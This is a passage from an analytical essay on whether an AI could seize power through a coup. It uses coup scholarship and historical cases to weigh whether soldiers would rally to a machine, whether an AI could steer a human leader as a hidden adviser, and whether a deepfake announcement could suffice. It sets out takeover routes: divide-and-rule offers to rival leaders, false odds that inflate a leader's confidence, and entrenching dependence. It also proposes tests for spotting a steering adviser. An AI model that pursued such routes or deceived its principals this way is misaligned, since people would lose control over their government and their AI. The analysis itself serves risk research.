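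Iraq in 2014 fits the argument. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had taken personal control of the special operations forces and enlarged them from about 4,500 to 10,000. He had also replaced experienced commanders in the regular army with loyal ones. That summer, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops across Baghdad to protect his position.

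De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom start civil wars, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which grew into a civil war. Singh argues that fear of civil war pushes officers on both sides to accept the likely winner. Members of a counterweight who expect the winner to disband it have less reason to accept him.

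### Plots that leave little trace

Informers and rival agencies detect plots mainly because plotters have to talk. If each officer they approach has a 5% chance of exposing them, deliberately or through carelessness, the chance of exposure is about 14% after three approaches and 79% after thirty. Counterbalancing raises this risk by increasing the number of units a coup needs, and so the number of conversations. Quinlivan argues that well-trained officers face a similar risk, because their detailed plans require more messages and leave more evidence to find.

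De Bruin points out that plotters who coordinate thoroughly beforehand may not need to move any troops and can simply announce that they have taken power. Satellites and sentries would see no troop movements, but many people would have known about the plot. A handful of plotters who tell almost nobody are harder to discover in advance, but they depend on strangers joining them after they move.

The most dangerous plot for a ruler is one among the officials responsible for detecting plots. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, attempted a coup that almost succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan attributes this near success to Kzar being the regime's only security chief, which left nobody to watch him. Iraq then created more security agencies, and by the late 1990s they had overlapping duties that the regime constantly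 reshuffled.

It is much harder to say how often such agencies catch a plot in time. If they caught most plots, we would expect fewer attempts under rulers who have more agencies, but De Bruin finds that attempts increase after a ruler creates a new intelligence service. That may only be because rulers create these services when they already fear a coup. The datasets cannot settle the matter because they record only open attempts, and so omit plots that an agency quietly broke up or that the plotters abandoned out of fear.

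Some coups have no plot for informers to detect. In March 2012 soldiers in Mali mutinied over the lack of resources for fighting rebels in the north. President Amadou Toumani Touré's government tried to calm them at an army base, and according to Powell, the coup that removed him arose spontaneously from that effort. An informer in the barracks could have reported only the soldiers' anger, which they had been expressing openly for some time.

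## The case that soldiers would not rally to an AI

Even a coup that nobody planned needs a leader. The soldiers who mutinied in Mali in 2012 ended up following Amadou Sanogo, a captain who was little known but whom any soldier could recognise as one of their own. It is hard to imagine them rallying to a computer program, and the coordination account of coups suggests why.

Suppose an AI system has privately convinced nine in ten officers that it should run the country. If each officer expects only three in ten of his colleagues to take orders from it, they will all stay in barracks. A general has less of this problem because officers have watched one another obey him for years. He has standing, meaning the rank, reputation and personal ties that lead soldiers to expect others to follow someone. An AI without standing could persuade every officer in private and still be unable to get them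 to act.

No published study seems to ask whether soldiers would rally to an AI, so the case that they would not has to draw on research about coups led by people. The closest work on AI may be Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which argues that enemies can limit a war when they share focal points, such as sparing each other's cities. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans and the AI would struggle to find limits that each expected the other to respect.

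Having little in common with an AI need not stop officers from converging on it. Goldstein's AI is one of the parties that must coordinate, but in a coup the officers must coordinate with each other, and they have a great deal in common. Schelling's students chose the clock at Grand Central Station because each expected the others to think of it, not because they had anything in common with it. A sceptic therefore has to show that officers would expect their colleagues to ignore an AI. The best evidence for this is how much standing has mattered in past coups.

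### Rank and position

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers 477 coup attempts by military officers between 1950 and 2017. Political insiders, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts, compared with 29% of the 286 attempts by officers outside the political elite.

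The gap does not come from one part of the world. If the same two rates held everywhere, we would expect about 82 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa, 70 in the Americas and 34 in Asia, given each region's mix of insiders and outsiders. The actual numbers were 83, 71 and 35. Only Europe, which had just 15 attempts, fits poorly.

Some insiders were not generals. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's coup of 1952, which Albrecht and colleagues count as an outsider's coup. They count his removal of General Naguib two years later as an insider's coup because Nasser now sat on the ruling junta. Singh goes by rank alone and finds that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank. The two approaches classify many coups differently but show the same pattern, which makes the pattern more credible.

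By either measure, an AI would start below the lowest category, since even a private belongs to the army. Albrecht and colleagues left out civilian-led events, so their data cannot show how much worse it would do. One warning is Senegal in 1962, where Mamadou Dia could not win over the army even though he was prime minister.

Deference to rank can persist even among officers in revolt. Orbach writes that the lieutenants and captains who occupied central Tokyo in 1936 had just assassinated political and military leaders, yet became timid, "almost paralyzed", whenever they met senior officers. In 1931, a society of middle-ranking Japanese officers twice abandoned plots once it became clear that senior generals would not support them or were ready to resist.

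However, Sutton's objection to Singh is that rank also brings troops. If troops explain the insiders' advantage, an AI would fail for lack of soldiers rather than lack of authority, and another source of force might make up for it. By contrast, Capozza (2026) claims in *When Coups Win* that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. In Capozza's model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to power together, so a minister with few troops may still have considerable weight.

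Capozza also gives a reason to distrust success rates altogether. Plotters choose when to move, so their success rate reflects the odds they were willing to accept. A defence minister, who already has a high position, might gain 1 from a successful coup and lose 3 from a failed one, so he waits until his chances exceed 75%. A frustrated captain who would gain 3 or lose 1 moves as soon as his chances exceed 25%. If both moved at the first acceptable moment, the minister would succeed in about 75% of his attempts and the captain in about 25%, even if the army were equally ready to follow either man.

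These payoffs are invented, but they are close to the real figures. Rank still seems to matter, since insiders made 40% of the attempts even though any army has far more captains and colonels than service chiefs. Ordinary officers may accept worse odds than insiders, but they seem to find few moments when their odds are good enough.

Coup leaders can succeed without high rank or office. Outsiders led 83 of the 229 successful coups, or 36%, and Rawlings took power in Ghana with about a dozen men. Since 2000, outsiders have made two-thirds of all attempts. But these men wore the same uniform as the soldiers they hoped to win over and had often served beside them, so their success does not show that a leader who isn't a soldier could do the same.

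### Ties among families in Haiti

Personal ties are harder to measure than rank. *Social Origins of Dictatorships* (Naidu, Robinson and Young 2021) measured them among Haiti's wealthy families. In September 1991 the army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, eight months after he took office. The US Treasury later published a sanctions list of people it accused of backing the coup, including sixteen members of the Brandt family, eight Mevs and seven Nadals.

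Naidu and colleagues used genealogies to map the connections among elite families and linked the families to the goods they imported. Families more central in this network were more likely to appear on the list. The relationship held after accounting for the families' economic interests, social characteristics and earlier involvement in politics.

One explanation is that supporters of a coup strengthen one another's incentives. In a simple model, each person's effort equals 1 plus a quarter of the combined effort of his contacts. Someone with no contacts contributes 1. If one person has two contacts who do not know each other, he contributes 1.71 and they each contribute 1.43. Each of the three contributes more because he expects his contacts to contribute more, and the person in the middle contributes the most because he has two contacts.

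In this model, a contact counts only if one person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. A brother-in-law who joins a coup can vouch for you afterwards and will probably bring his cousins. An AI can hold conversations with thousands of officers at once, but an officer may ask it for advice every day without gaining any such reason to think it would bring others along.

The study doesn't establish that ties caused participation, and Naidu and colleagues warn against reading it as conclusive evidence of a one-way effect. The sanctions list records accusations, and American officials may have known more about the best-connected families. These families also paid for the coup, while soldiers carried it out.

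That last point also weakens the sceptic's case. The families had no military rank, yet the *New York Times* reported at the time that some wealthy Haitians had offered soldiers and police officers as much as $5,000 each to take part. In the two colonels' game, an advance payment worth 1, kept whatever happens, lowers the confidence each man needs in the other from 75% to 50%. An AI with access to money might make the same offer.

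But the Brandt and Nadal families had already funded an attempt to overthrow the dictator François Duvalier in 1968, and people knew where to find them. The families accused of involvement in the first coup against Aristide also seem to have been rewarded. After a second coup removed him in 2004, retail prices of the goods they imported rose compared with those of other goods. An officer who took an AI's money would have no such history to go on, and he would still have to wonder whether his colleagues had taken its money too.

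### The uniform in Köpenick and Madrid

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and stopped a group of soldiers in Berlin. He ordered them to follow him, collected a few more, and took about ten men by train to the nearby town of Köpenick. They occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor. Voigt left with some 4,000 marks from the town's funds, and the police took ten days to catch him.

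None of the soldiers had met Voigt. Each saw a captain's uniform and knew that the men beside him saw it too and had learned to obey it. A soldier who asked for proof would have risked punishment and could not count on the others to back him up. Voigt had no authority, but the uniform led each soldier to expect the others to obey, which is the expectation a coup leader needs.

Modern experiments also suggest that people respond to a position more than to the person who holds it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, a scientist told participants to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to someone failing a memory test. Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that people followed such orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

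An AI could perhaps use signs of authority as Voigt did, and it could produce a signed order or a familiar voice much more easily than he obtained his coat. But his trick relied on the army's own rules about whom to obey. It shows that soldiers may obey an impostor they mistake for an officer, and gives little reason to think they would follow someone who openly had no authority. The trick also lasted only an afternoon, and nobody of higher rank contradicted him, whereas a ruler facing a coup would immediately try to countermand the false orders.

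During the Spanish coup attempt of 23 February 1981, a uniform helped a man everybody already knew to rally the army. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 men from the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, took the members of parliament hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The plotters had told other officers that King Juan Carlos approved. A little after one in the morning, the king appeared on television in the uniform of a captain general, the army's highest rank, and said that he had ordered the military authorities to defend the constitutional order. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

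Seeing the king in uniform on television reminded viewers that he was their commander-in-chief, and each officer knew the others had been reminded too. His words also mattered, because the plotters had been using his name to recruit. But Singh may give the broadcast too much credit. The king had spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and some of them may have made up their minds during those calls, before any public signal. In either case they were responding to the king's office, and an AI making the same calls would have had to give them a reason to listen.

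An institution can sometimes have standing without showing a leader or troops. The Institute for Advanced Study describes Turkey's "e-coup" of 2007, in which the army posted a commentary on its website. Anyone could have written the text, but it alarmed people because the army had published it and had removed governments before. The e-coup failed. The government called an early election and won, and its candidate became president.

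### What standing supplies

Rank, ties and uniforms give a leader several different things, and an AI would not lack all of them to the same degree.

A widely used AI may be better known than any general, but to rally to it, officers need to know it as something their colleagues obey, not just as a tool. They may also doubt who is speaking, since thousands of copies of the same system can run at once and a person could be directing any of them. The Turkish coup plotters' statement in 2016 had the same weakness because it was unsigned, but an AI's statement would have it even if the AI gave its name.

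A leader also needs a way to address officers together. An AI that officers already use every day might reach them all more easily than a colonel, who has to seize a television station. But a private message leaves each officer unsure what the others have received, and an AI has no authority to call a meeting like the one that brought down Acheampong.

Officers also look for credible promises and threats. A general's promise of promotions is credible because he expects to work with the same officers afterwards, and they could overthrow him if he cheated them. His threats are credible if he has loyal troops to carry them out. An AI with no troops has to rely on money, secrets or favours, and convince officers that it will keep its promises after it no longer needs their help. A version of this commitment problem gives presidential guards a reason to resist a coup.

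The last thing is shared risk. A leader's confidence is informative when he would also suffer if the coup failed, as with Singh's general who shows his face on television. If the general gains 1 from success and loses 3 from failure, he appears only if he puts his chances above 75%. An AI with the same gain that loses only 0.1 by failing would go ahead at anything above about 9%, so soldiers could infer very little about its chances from its claim of victory.

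An AI might have a lot to lose from a failed coup, since its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it. However, officers would have to believe that the AI cared about this. They can easily see that a general does not want to be shot, but they have no comparable way to see what an AI values.

An AI that spoke through a trusted officer could borrow much of what it lacked, at the price of depending on him.

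### Whether people obey machines

Older studies of obedience to machines used robots. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot giving the orders, and with a human giving them to a control group. Modern versions stop at the tenth button, or 150 volts, to protect participants, according to Science in Poland. Two people in each group withdrew, so participants obeyed the robot as much as the human. Obedience this high leaves little room for a difference to appear, and the study took place in a university laboratory, where the robot had the researchers' authority behind it.

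In a later study, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), people did dull work under a human or a humanoid robot. About 63% obeyed the robot, compared with 75% for the human, and those working under the robot were slower and less effective, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. Reluctant workers may be good enough for filing documents, but a coup needs people who will act quickly and take risks.

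The most useful evidence on this question comes from *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), which reports an experiment with 977 Americans in December 2025. Each participant saw twenty ten-cent coins, one of which disappeared every second, and could press a button at any time to keep whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed, which happened after twelve seconds, so obeying cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

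Some participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others learned that a fellow participant had chosen it. In the first group 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the second, a difference well within chance. Suri and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the human's rule more often.

They also asked participants how many others they thought had followed the rule, and the answers were much the same whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person. This weakens the sceptic's argument more than the obedience itself does, because that argument depends on people expecting others to ignore a machine.

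But the human who set the rule was an anonymous stranger, so the result shows that an AI can match a person with no standing and leaves open whether it could match a general. People who felt closer to the rule-setter were also readier to follow the rule when they expected others to do so, and participants on average felt less close to ChatGPT than to other participants (3.9 against 5.7 on an eleven-point scale). Comradeship may therefore matter more when people base their choices on what others do, as officers in a coup must, and this would put an AI at a disadvantage.

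In the coin task, it was not dangerous to be the only one who obeyed. Suri and colleagues cite a study by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to the colonels' problem. It included coordination games and a stag hunt, in which a player gains from cooperating only if the other player cooperates too. Players coordinated less successfully when ChatGPT made decisions on people's behalf than when only humans played. This result supports the sceptic only indirectly, because ChatGPT was choosing for a player, whereas an AI leading a coup would be asking humans to choose.

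Averages may also hide the people who matter most. *When Humans Obey AI* uses six studies, with 972 participants in total, to build a questionnaire measuring how readily people defer to AI. In one study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, told participants to cheat in a dice game, and those who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on narcissism and related traits. In Granovetter's threshold model, a few people willing to move early can decide what everyone else does, so even a few such people in an army could be dangerous. However, a few disagreeable officers known to take orders from a chatbot may put their colleagues off.

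Researchers also disagree about whether people conform to groups of machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow (2025)* reviews several robot versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group gives an obviously wrong answer and the experimenter watches whether the participant goes along. One study found no significant conformity, another found that people did conform, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. Other work in the review found that people's tastes changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot addressed them directly. An AI might therefore influence a group of officers more by persuading one in front of the rest than by arguing with each of them.

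Obedience research also offers mixed evidence on comradeship. One theory holds that people obey more when they identify with the person giving the orders, but *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* notes that later studies have not always found this. If the theory is wrong, an AI's lack of comrades may be less of a disadvantage than the sceptic thinks.

All of these experiments used civilians and small stakes, and none asked people to turn against a lawful superior. An officer who obeys an AI in a coup disobeys his government, and he may be executed if others don't join. This probably makes him more cautious than the participants about following any leader, especially one that nobody has followed before. But novelty is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a single well-known success could remove it.

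### The observation that would decide the matter

Whether soldiers would rally to an AI depends on what each expects the others to do, so asking them whether they would obey one would not settle the question. A better test would give groups of serving officers a harmless version of the colonels' game, with real money at stake and a heavy loss for anyone who joins alone. Every group would hear the same public message urging them to join, but it would come from an AI in one group, an unknown officer in another and a senior officer they knew in a third. Before choosing, each participant would estimate how many of the others would join.

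The sceptic is right if officers who say they would follow the AI still stay out because they expect their colleagues not to follow it. If they think their colleagues are almost as likely to follow the AI as the senior officer, then a machine can acquire standing, and the sceptic's case rests on habits that could change. If they think their colleagues are no more likely to follow the AI than the unknown officer, the AI would be roughly where Sanogo began, but without being a soldier.

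A game can't reproduce the fear of being shot, so the strongest evidence would come from a real crisis. In it, units would lose contact with headquarters, receive conflicting instructions from an AI and a recognised superior, and have to choose between them, knowing that other units faced the same choice. If several commanders independently followed the AI because each assumed the others would, it would be very hard to defend the claim that soldiers will not rally to an AI.

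## The case that an AI would act through a human leader

Even if soldiers would never rally to an AI, a misaligned AI could work through a human leader they would follow. A general, a president or a faction leader already has the standing an AI lacks. If such a leader took power with an AI's help and then could not govern without it, the AI might come to control a state whose officers had never agreed to obey it.

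On this view, the AI needs one person to accept its help, which he can do in private, rather than thousands of officers to expect one another to follow a machine.

### The offer to an ambitious leader

The argument starts with an AI using divide and rule. It offers ambitious people ways to increase their own power and gains influence whenever one accepts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn mainly about people who would use AI to seize power for themselves, but such people would also be useful to an AI with its own aims.

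Someone planning an illegal takeover has reasons to remove the checks that might catch a misaligned AI. He may train his systems to hide their loyalty to him from auditors, deploy them without proper safeguards, or carry out plans that he does not fully understand. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a coup leader also cannot easily use humans to control his AI systems, because most humans would oppose the coup.

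If an AI offers its help to rival faction leaders, they may all accept even if they would all be better off refusing.

| | Second leader accepts | Second leader refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First leader accepts | −2, −2 | 2, −3 |
| First leader refuses | −3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first leader's payoff is again listed first. If his rival refuses, he gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If his rival accepts, he loses 2 by accepting and 3 by refusing. He therefore does better by accepting, whatever he expects his rival to do, and the same is true for his rival. Both accept and end up worse off than if they had both refused, because the AI now has a hold on each side. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the two colonels, neither leader needs confidence in the other before he acts.

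In the 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to make such a bargain with an AI. His guest, the researcher Carl Shulman, replied that a government that refused would have to worry that others might accept.

A reliable penalty that lowered each leader's payoff from accepting by 3 would lead both to refuse instead. If his rival refused, a leader would get −1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. If his rival accepted, he would get −5 for accepting and −3 for refusing. Rules that stop ambitious people from seizing power would therefore also close off one of an AI's routes to power.

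Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* uses a game-theoretic model to explain why people who share a threat gain by uniting, and why the threat gains by dividing them. Their example is the quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones. Coups follow a similar logic, but the model does not predict how a general would respond to an AI's offer.

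Making the offer is also risky for the AI. If each leader it approached had a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of ten would do so would be about 89%. The AI would have to choose well, but the people most willing to accept may be the ones fellow officers trust least.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

The main historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 99% of his army was local. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and ruled them too.

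Cortés was fighting other Spaniards at the same time. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated this force and took the survivors into his own army. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men fought one another while still putting down local rebellions. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that people so divided could exploit the divisions of others.

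Kokotajlo suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers "somehow" become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. The word "somehow" leaves unexplained how the advisers come to rule, which is the most important step here.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, the conqueror offers a better Schelling point than his rivals do and beats them in battle, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. Shulman likewise said that the Spaniards "became a Schelling point for coalitions to form". Because the Spaniards were a visible armed force that others openly joined, the conquest is a poor model for a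 hidden adviser. It better fits an AI that soldiers would rally to, which the sceptic doubts would happen.

Historical research complicates the comparison further. A commenter on the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, objected that Kokotajlo's audience was treating the native peoples as a single mass. They were already hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest local powers. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, could reasonably have thought they were using him, and they kept a favoured status after the conquest. The commenter added that the Spaniards at first left local power structures mostly intact, worked through local elites, and took a very long time to establish direct control.

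Historians also give disease a large role. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and dramatically weakened its army. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from a plague. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so we can learn less from his success about how an outsider comes to rule a state.

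### What an adviser could change

An adviser could affect a coup without any officer knowing that it existed.

First, an AI could judge who would join. Suppose a general has the same payoffs as the two colonels, so he moves only if success is more than 75% likely. Half of his opportunities have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. If he can't tell them apart, each looks like a 60% chance and he never moves. If an AI adviser could tell them apart, he would act on those with a 90% chance and gain 0.6 on average each time he acted. The advice would make a large difference without changing any officer's mind. But an AI that saw only officers' outward behaviour would be fooled, like anyone else, by those who hid their views.

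Second, it could carry assurances between people who are afraid to meet. Suppose the two colonels both confide in the same go-between, which promises to say "go" only if both are willing. Each colonel thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing. If both fully trust the go-between, hearing "go" is enough to make them join.

Officers have less reason to act on an AI go-between's "go" if they suspect that it wants a coup for its own reasons. Suppose a dishonest go-between says "go" every time. A colonel who is 80% sure that the go-between is honest will, on hearing "go", put the chance that his colleague is willing at about 83%, which is above the 75% he needs. If he is only 50% sure, the chance is about 67%, and he stays in barracks. He has to be more than two-thirds sure that the go-between is honest. An AI known to have aims of its own would struggle to meet that threshold, and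 one that followed the law would refuse the role or report the request. The exchange would also leave a record that investigators could read.

Third, an adviser could help with timing. Knowing which side of the tipping point the army was on would be very valuable, but in the earlier example one percentage point of support separated collapse from victory, and no real estimate is likely to be that precise. Commanders can also recognise some good moments without help, as Ghana's did in 1978 when Acheampong's letter gave them an innocent reason to meet.

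The AI also gains the leader's credibility, so officers never have to decide whether they trust a machine. They take a general's appearance on television as a sign that he expects to win, but his estimate may come from the AI advising him. If the real chance is 60% and the AI tells him it is 85%, he will appear, and officers will draw the same conclusion as if he were well informed. Their reaction may then push the chance above 75%, so that the false advice comes true.

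### Would power pass to the adviser?

None of this explains why the AI adviser would end up ruling. Officers who rally to a general obey the general. If he dislikes the AI's advice, he can ignore it or switch to another company's system.

Many powerful advisers have depended entirely on their masters. Thomas Cromwell ran much of the English government for Henry VIII in the 1530s, but he had no following that could protect him when the king had him executed in 1540. The mayors of the palace, who served the Merovingian kings of the Franks, did better because they controlled land and armies, and by the eighth century the kings were little more than figureheads. Even so, the mayor Pepin the Short sought the pope's approval before he deposed the last Merovingian king in 751, which suggests that the powerless king still had a standing that Pepin's soldiers could not give him.

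A figurehead can also turn his standing against the people behind him. The young officers who overthrew Egypt's monarchy in 1952 were little known, so they made General Naguib their public leader. When they tried to drop him in February 1954, protests by crowds and part of the army forced them to take him back within days. Nasser removed him for good that November.

The Spaniards had similar trouble with the emperors they controlled. Cortés held Moctezuma hostage and ruled the Aztec capital through him for some months, until its people rebelled. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards then murdered Moctezuma. Spanish chroniclers wrote that he died from stones thrown by his own people, and if they were right, he had already lost the authority that made him useful. In Peru the Spaniards set up Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish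 reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital and his support dwindled. The Spaniards survived the revolt because they had soldiers and allies of their own.

The conquistadors did not keep the power they won. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* reports that the Spanish crown curtailed Cortés's power because of his popularity and wealth. By the mid-sixteenth century, according to World History Encyclopedia, a more systematic colonial government had replaced the conquistadors. Kokotajlo thinks their claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting them audiences with local rulers, so they may have depended on the crown's authority from the start.

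Patel cites Lyndon Johnson as an example of successful deception. Johnson spent decades persuading Southern conservatives that he was their ally, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected. But Johnson held the office himself, so his backers could not easily remove him. If an AI acted through a patron, the patron would hold the office and could still try to remove the AI.

In these cases, the people who ruled from behind a figurehead had armed followers, and an AI with none looks more like Cromwell. But Henry had other ministers to turn to, while a leader who had replaced most of his staff with AI systems might have nobody else who could run his government. A leader who had just broken the law to take power would also have many enemies, and the AI would know what he had done.

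A leader might keep an AI adviser that he knows is steering him. Suppose he rates the harm of being steered at 3 and the harm of being overthrown at 10. If dismissing the AI brings a 40% chance of overthrow, the expected harm of dismissal is 4, so he keeps it. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm is 2, so he dismisses it. Whether power passes to the adviser depends largely on whether he can still govern without it.

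The AI's lack of standing may even make it more attractive to a ruler. Rulers who fear coups distrust capable generals because officers might follow them. Officers are unlikely to follow an AI, so the ruler may involve it in matters that he would hide from his chief of staff.

### Whose takeover it would be

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, distinguishes between an AI taking over and a person using AI to take over. He thinks human takeover could plausibly be worse, partly because humans fall far short of their own moral standards. An adviser that gradually becomes the real ruler does not fit neatly into either category.

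Finnveden once argued that a successful AI-enabled coup would be evidence against the danger of an AI takeover. AI systems capable of taking a country would have handed power to the person who instructed them, which suggests that their developers had aligned them well. A critic replied that a misaligned AI that found humans convenient for taking over the United States might keep using them while it gathered more power. Finnveden accepted the point and said that it raised a question of definition. An AI that is almost certain to come out on top might keep a human leader in place only because he is useful in international politics, while he believes he is in charge. It is unclear whether that would be a human takeover or an AI takeover.

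He concluded that the label makes no practical difference to how much one kind of takeover reduces the risk of the other. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures contain a coup by a person with AI help, and that in 4 of the 10 the AI later takes control from that person. We count 10 human takeovers if we go by who holds office on the first day, but 6 human takeovers and 4 AI takeovers if we go by who finally has control. The futures are the same either way, but it would be a mistake to count all 10 as human takeovers and then assume that each had prevented an AI takeover.

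When an AI acts through a human leader, a more useful test of who rules than the definition of a coup is whose wishes prevail when the two disagree. A leader who could dismiss the AI but chooses to keep it still rules, but if every attempt to dismiss it would fail, the AI rules even if he never tries. The definition of a coup doesn't settle who rules afterwards because it concerns only who removes the executive.

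The test is hard to apply to an AI that shapes what the leader wants, because the two may never openly disagree. Control may also pass to the AI so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

### Signs that an adviser is steering

A leader who takes his AI's advice 95% of the time may be under its control, or he may have an excellent adviser, so we can infer little about control from how often he agrees with it.

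The direction of its mistakes is more informative, because an honest adviser's errors should not consistently favour its own interests. Suppose an AI makes 20 predictions that it rates 80% likely on matters where it has nothing at stake, and 16 come true, as expected. It makes another 20 at the same confidence about the dangers of reducing its own role, and only 8 come true. If the second set were as reliable as the first and the predictions were independent, a result that bad would occur about once in 10,000 times. Someone would have to record the predictions in advance, and the leader would have to ignore some of the warnings to find out whether the dangers were real.

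Investigators could also ask the AI the same question twice, with the names of two rival officers swapped. If it recommends the same officer both times, even though the facts about the two have been exchanged, it favours that officer for some reason it has not given. They could compare the reports that reached the leader with the originals, to see whether the AI had left out the same kind of news each time. An AI adviser from another developer could review the same evidence, although the two systems might share a bias.

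The best evidence of whether the AI was steering the leader would come when he tried to hand some of its work to people he trusted. If his orders stalled, or if the AI reported that every such step was disastrous while independent observers found it harmless, he would have good reason to think that it was steering him. A smooth handover would be weaker evidence that it was not, because an AI that recognised the test could give up a little influence to keep the rest.

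## The case that a believable announcement would be enough

A leader who takes power with an AI's help may later turn on it, so an AI might prefer to take power without a human leader. If Singh is right, officers in a coup respond to a public claim that one side has already won. AI systems can now make such a claim with the face and voice of a well-known general. On this view, an AI would not need rank or comrades, because soldiers would think they were hearing a general who had both.

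Singh's cases give the argument some support. In Moscow in 1991, untrue stories of mass desertion helped defeat plotters who had far more force than Yeltsin. But Yeltsin was a real man whom soldiers could see and hear, and his allies spread the stories. It is much less clear that a false claim could have the same effect without a real leader and allies.

### Reaching everyone, and everyone knowing it

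A claim of victory can win officers over only if it is public, they know it is public, and each expects it to move the others. Synthetic media (AI-generated sound, images or video) can help persuade officers that others will follow, because a forgery carries the authority of the person it imitates. The forger still needs a way to broadcast it to them.

Suppose the first colonel sees a forged video of the army chief. He thinks his colleague is 90% likely to join if he has seen it too, and 10% likely if he hasn't. If the video is spreading on social media and he thinks there is a 50% chance that his colleague has seen it, the chance that his colleague joins is also 50%, below the 75% he needs. If the only national station had carried the same video and he was 95% sure that his colleague had been tuned in, the chance would be 86%.

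### Gabon, January 2019

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed abroad for months while his government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of his health. On 31 December it released a video of his New Year's address. He moved stiffly in it, and many people, including his political rival Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers tried to overthrow him.

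Analysts found no sign that the video was forged. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, Bongo's appearance was most probably due to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) argues that the idea of deepfakes was enough to speed up the crisis, and notes that the plotters cited the video as part of their motivation.

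However, the plotters do not seem to have called the video a fake. *Gabon arrests four military officers after coup attempt* (Obangome, 2019) reports that Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, who read their statement on national radio at about 4:30 a.m. on 7 January, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. The EastAfrican's *Gabon* quotes the soldiers calling the address "a pitiful sight". They took the footage as real evidence that the president was unfit. Talk of a deepfake may have added to the suspicion, but their stated reason did not depend on it.

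The Gabon case also tests whether an announcement is enough, because some armed men did act. Obiang was a real officer, and he spoke in uniform from a national station with two armed soldiers behind him. According to the Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon*, the plotters had no support in the military hierarchy and did not control the weapons of the Republican Guard, to which they belonged. About 300 civilians gathered outside the station, but no other unit took up arms for the plotters. Gendarmes stormed the station, killed two of the plotters and arrested others.

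The statement was also weak by Singh's standard. Obiang said that one unit was carrying out the coup while others monitored the situation, which amounted to admitting that most of the army had not joined.

Fact-Check Ghana reported that soldiers overthrew Bongo in August 2023 and named General Brice Oligui Nguema, the head of the Republican Guard, as their leader. Nguema had both the rank and the troops that Obiang lacked, so we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more. But a convincing forgery on a hijacked station would have given Obiang only access to a microphone, which he already had.

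### Coups that existed only online

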